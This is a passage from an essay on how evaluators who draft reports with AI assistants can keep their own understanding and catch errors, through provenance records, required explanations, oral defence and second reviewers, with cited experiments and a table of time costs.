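Provenance tools record where the parts of a text came from. HaLLMark, which *Who Owns the Text?* cites, logs and displays a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. The editor built for *Who Owns the Text?* shows an AI suggestion in grey only until the writer accepts it, then turns it black like the rest of the document. An evaluator who reopens a report three weeks later needs the AI's text to still be marked.

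Even lasting marks can miss ideas that people have put into their own words. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, 4% to 15% of participants with a chatbot pasted its text into their essays, depending on the group, but 64% to 94% wrote sentences that overlapped with its replies. Some of the overlap probably came from everyone using the same documents, but a tool that tracks only pasted text would miss the rest. Someone who read the full transcript would see that the assistant was first to mention ambiguous instructions.

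Evaluators may not keep the transcript and first draft unless the software saves them automatically. Mirończuk cites an analysis of scientific publishing in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI use, but only about 0.1% of the articles examined since 2023 disclosed using it.

A record of AI use can restore people's memory of which ideas came from the AI, but as Mirończuk argues, it does not show that the signer can understand, justify and defend a claim. The record would be more useful if it also listed the checks behind each conclusion. The colleague would learn more from "Read all six tampered logs; did not search the 194 clean ones" than from "drafted with AI". Listing the checks would also stop the evaluator from later believing they had done a search they only meant to do.

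### Explaining the report before signing it

Of these remedies, asking people to explain what the AI wrote has the most direct evidence. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, randomly divided 78 novice programmers into three groups of 26. They had up to 90 minutes to build an application for choosing courses. One group worked by hand, another used an AI assistant freely, and the third had to explain the assistant's code before adding it to the program. A second AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5. Programmers who scored below 3 got guiding questions from the model and had to try again.

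The experimenter then switched off the AI and inserted a bug that made chosen courses disappear when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| Group | Average building time | Repaired the error |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88 min | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| AI, no explanations | 48 min | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with required explanations | 65 min | 16 of 26 (62%) |

Explaining the code took about 16 minutes longer and was followed by far more repairs. The groups were small, so the true gap in repair rates between the two AI groups could be anywhere from about 12 to 59 percentage points. The six programmers who succeeded after using AI freely had asked it for explanations much more often than the others, which fits earlier findings on how people use AI to write code.

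The result may overstate how much people's general understanding improves. The program always asked how the code handled "state updates", meaning how it tracked changes such as a newly chosen course, and the inserted error affected those updates. Participants had therefore practised explaining the part that later broke. If a laboratory always asked evaluators about sample size, they might get good at explaining sample size and still overlook a misread log.

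Participants could also see the code while they explained it, and they looked for the error on the same day. So the experiment supports explaining AI work before accepting it, but it doesn't test whether people can explain it from memory or weeks later.

Explaining also seems to help people judge how much they know. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three alternatives, using 85 students and recent graduates. One alternative asked users to explain its answer in their own words and then corrected their explanations. After learning about a concept this way, people rated their understanding at 4.3 out of 5 and scored 2.4 out of 3 on a test. Users of the ordinary chatbot rated themselves higher, at 4.7, but scored only 1.9.

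The difference in test scores was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Users of a chatbot that gave hints clearly outscored users of the ordinary chatbot on a harder puzzle. One participant who had to explain an answer admitted scrolling up to look at it first, so this was not a memory test either.

No experiment appears to have tested asking people to defend an AI-drafted report from memory. The nearest example is a teaching practice described in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), in which a teacher questions students about code they may have written with AI. Each interview lasts at most ten minutes, and the teacher removes all explanatory comments from the code beforehand. Students who can't show that they verified their results fail, regardless of their total score. Students know about the interview in advance and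 could rehearse with an AI, but the teacher considers such rehearsal part of the work.

Warning evaluators about such an interview takes almost no effort. The warning may help by itself, since people who expect a memory test can offset much of the memory loss that offloading causes.

An evaluator could answer "What did you conclude?" by repeating the assistant's sentence. Trattner proposes questions that people cannot answer by copying a verdict, such as which change in the evidence would alter it. For example, the colleague could ask what would happen to the conclusion if a seventh run turned out to involve tampering. The conclusion would stand if that run's instructions were ambiguous, but the word "only" would be false if they were clear. Trattner has tested the theory behind these questions only in computer simulations.

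### A second reader

A second reviewer who took no part in the drafting has no memory of the report to mislead them. But they also know less about the work. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, programmers missed 20% of the errors in code they had made with AI and 33.1% of those in code they had never seen. If two such people searched the same program and their misses were unrelated, both would overlook:

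0.20 × 0.331 ≈ 0.066, or 6.6% of the errors

That would be about a third of what the first person missed alone. In practice, the benefit would probably be smaller, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) offers some reassurance about handing AI-assisted work to someone new. Developers working without AI extended programs that other people had previously extended with or without it. The quality of the new developers' code did not differ significantly between the two cases. However, these developers had to extend code, whereas an evaluator's reviewer has to find what is wrong with a report.

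The reviewer should judge the evidence before reading the draft, because people tend to agree with a suggested answer once they have seen it. In the example, the reviewer would get the six tampered logs and some clean ones, and be asked how the two groups differ. They should not use the same assistant, which might repeat its mistake. This review can catch errors that the evaluator no longer notices, but it doesn't change the evaluator's understanding unless the evaluator and reviewer discuss where they disagree.

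### What this would cost the evaluator

The evaluator from the opening example could combine these methods:

| Step | What it protects | Evidence | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the verdict and reasons before seeing a draft | The evaluator's own reasoning | Direct tests on other tasks, with mixed results | 20 min |
| Explain five main conclusions in writing before accepting them | Understanding | One direct test, on novice programmers | 11 min |
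| Note who proposed each conclusion and who checked it | Source memory | Inference | 10 min |
| Answer a colleague's questions without the report | Recall and explanation | Inference and teaching practice | 20 min (two people) |
| Have a second person judge the logs | Detection of remaining errors | Inference | 60 min |

The first figure is how long participants with late access worked alone in the longer version of Zhi and colleagues' experiment. The second comes from Sankaranarayanan, whose participants typically spent 14 minutes on between six and seven explanations, about two minutes each. The interview takes each person ten minutes, as in the teacher's course. The other two figures are guesses, and a second reader would need much longer if the logs ran to hundreds of pages.

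Together the steps take about two hours, or 5% of the 40-hour week the evaluator spent on the test. That time is worth spending if the colleague's decision to release the agent depends on the report. For a routine report, the evaluator could write the verdict first, let the software save the transcript, and skip the rest.

If the report is due the same afternoon, using the assistant from the start may produce a better text. But in the ten-minute version of the experiment, people remembered little no matter when they had the chatbot, or whether they had it at all. In that case, the evaluator should tell the colleague which logs nobody has read and postpone the second review until there is time for it, ideally before the release.
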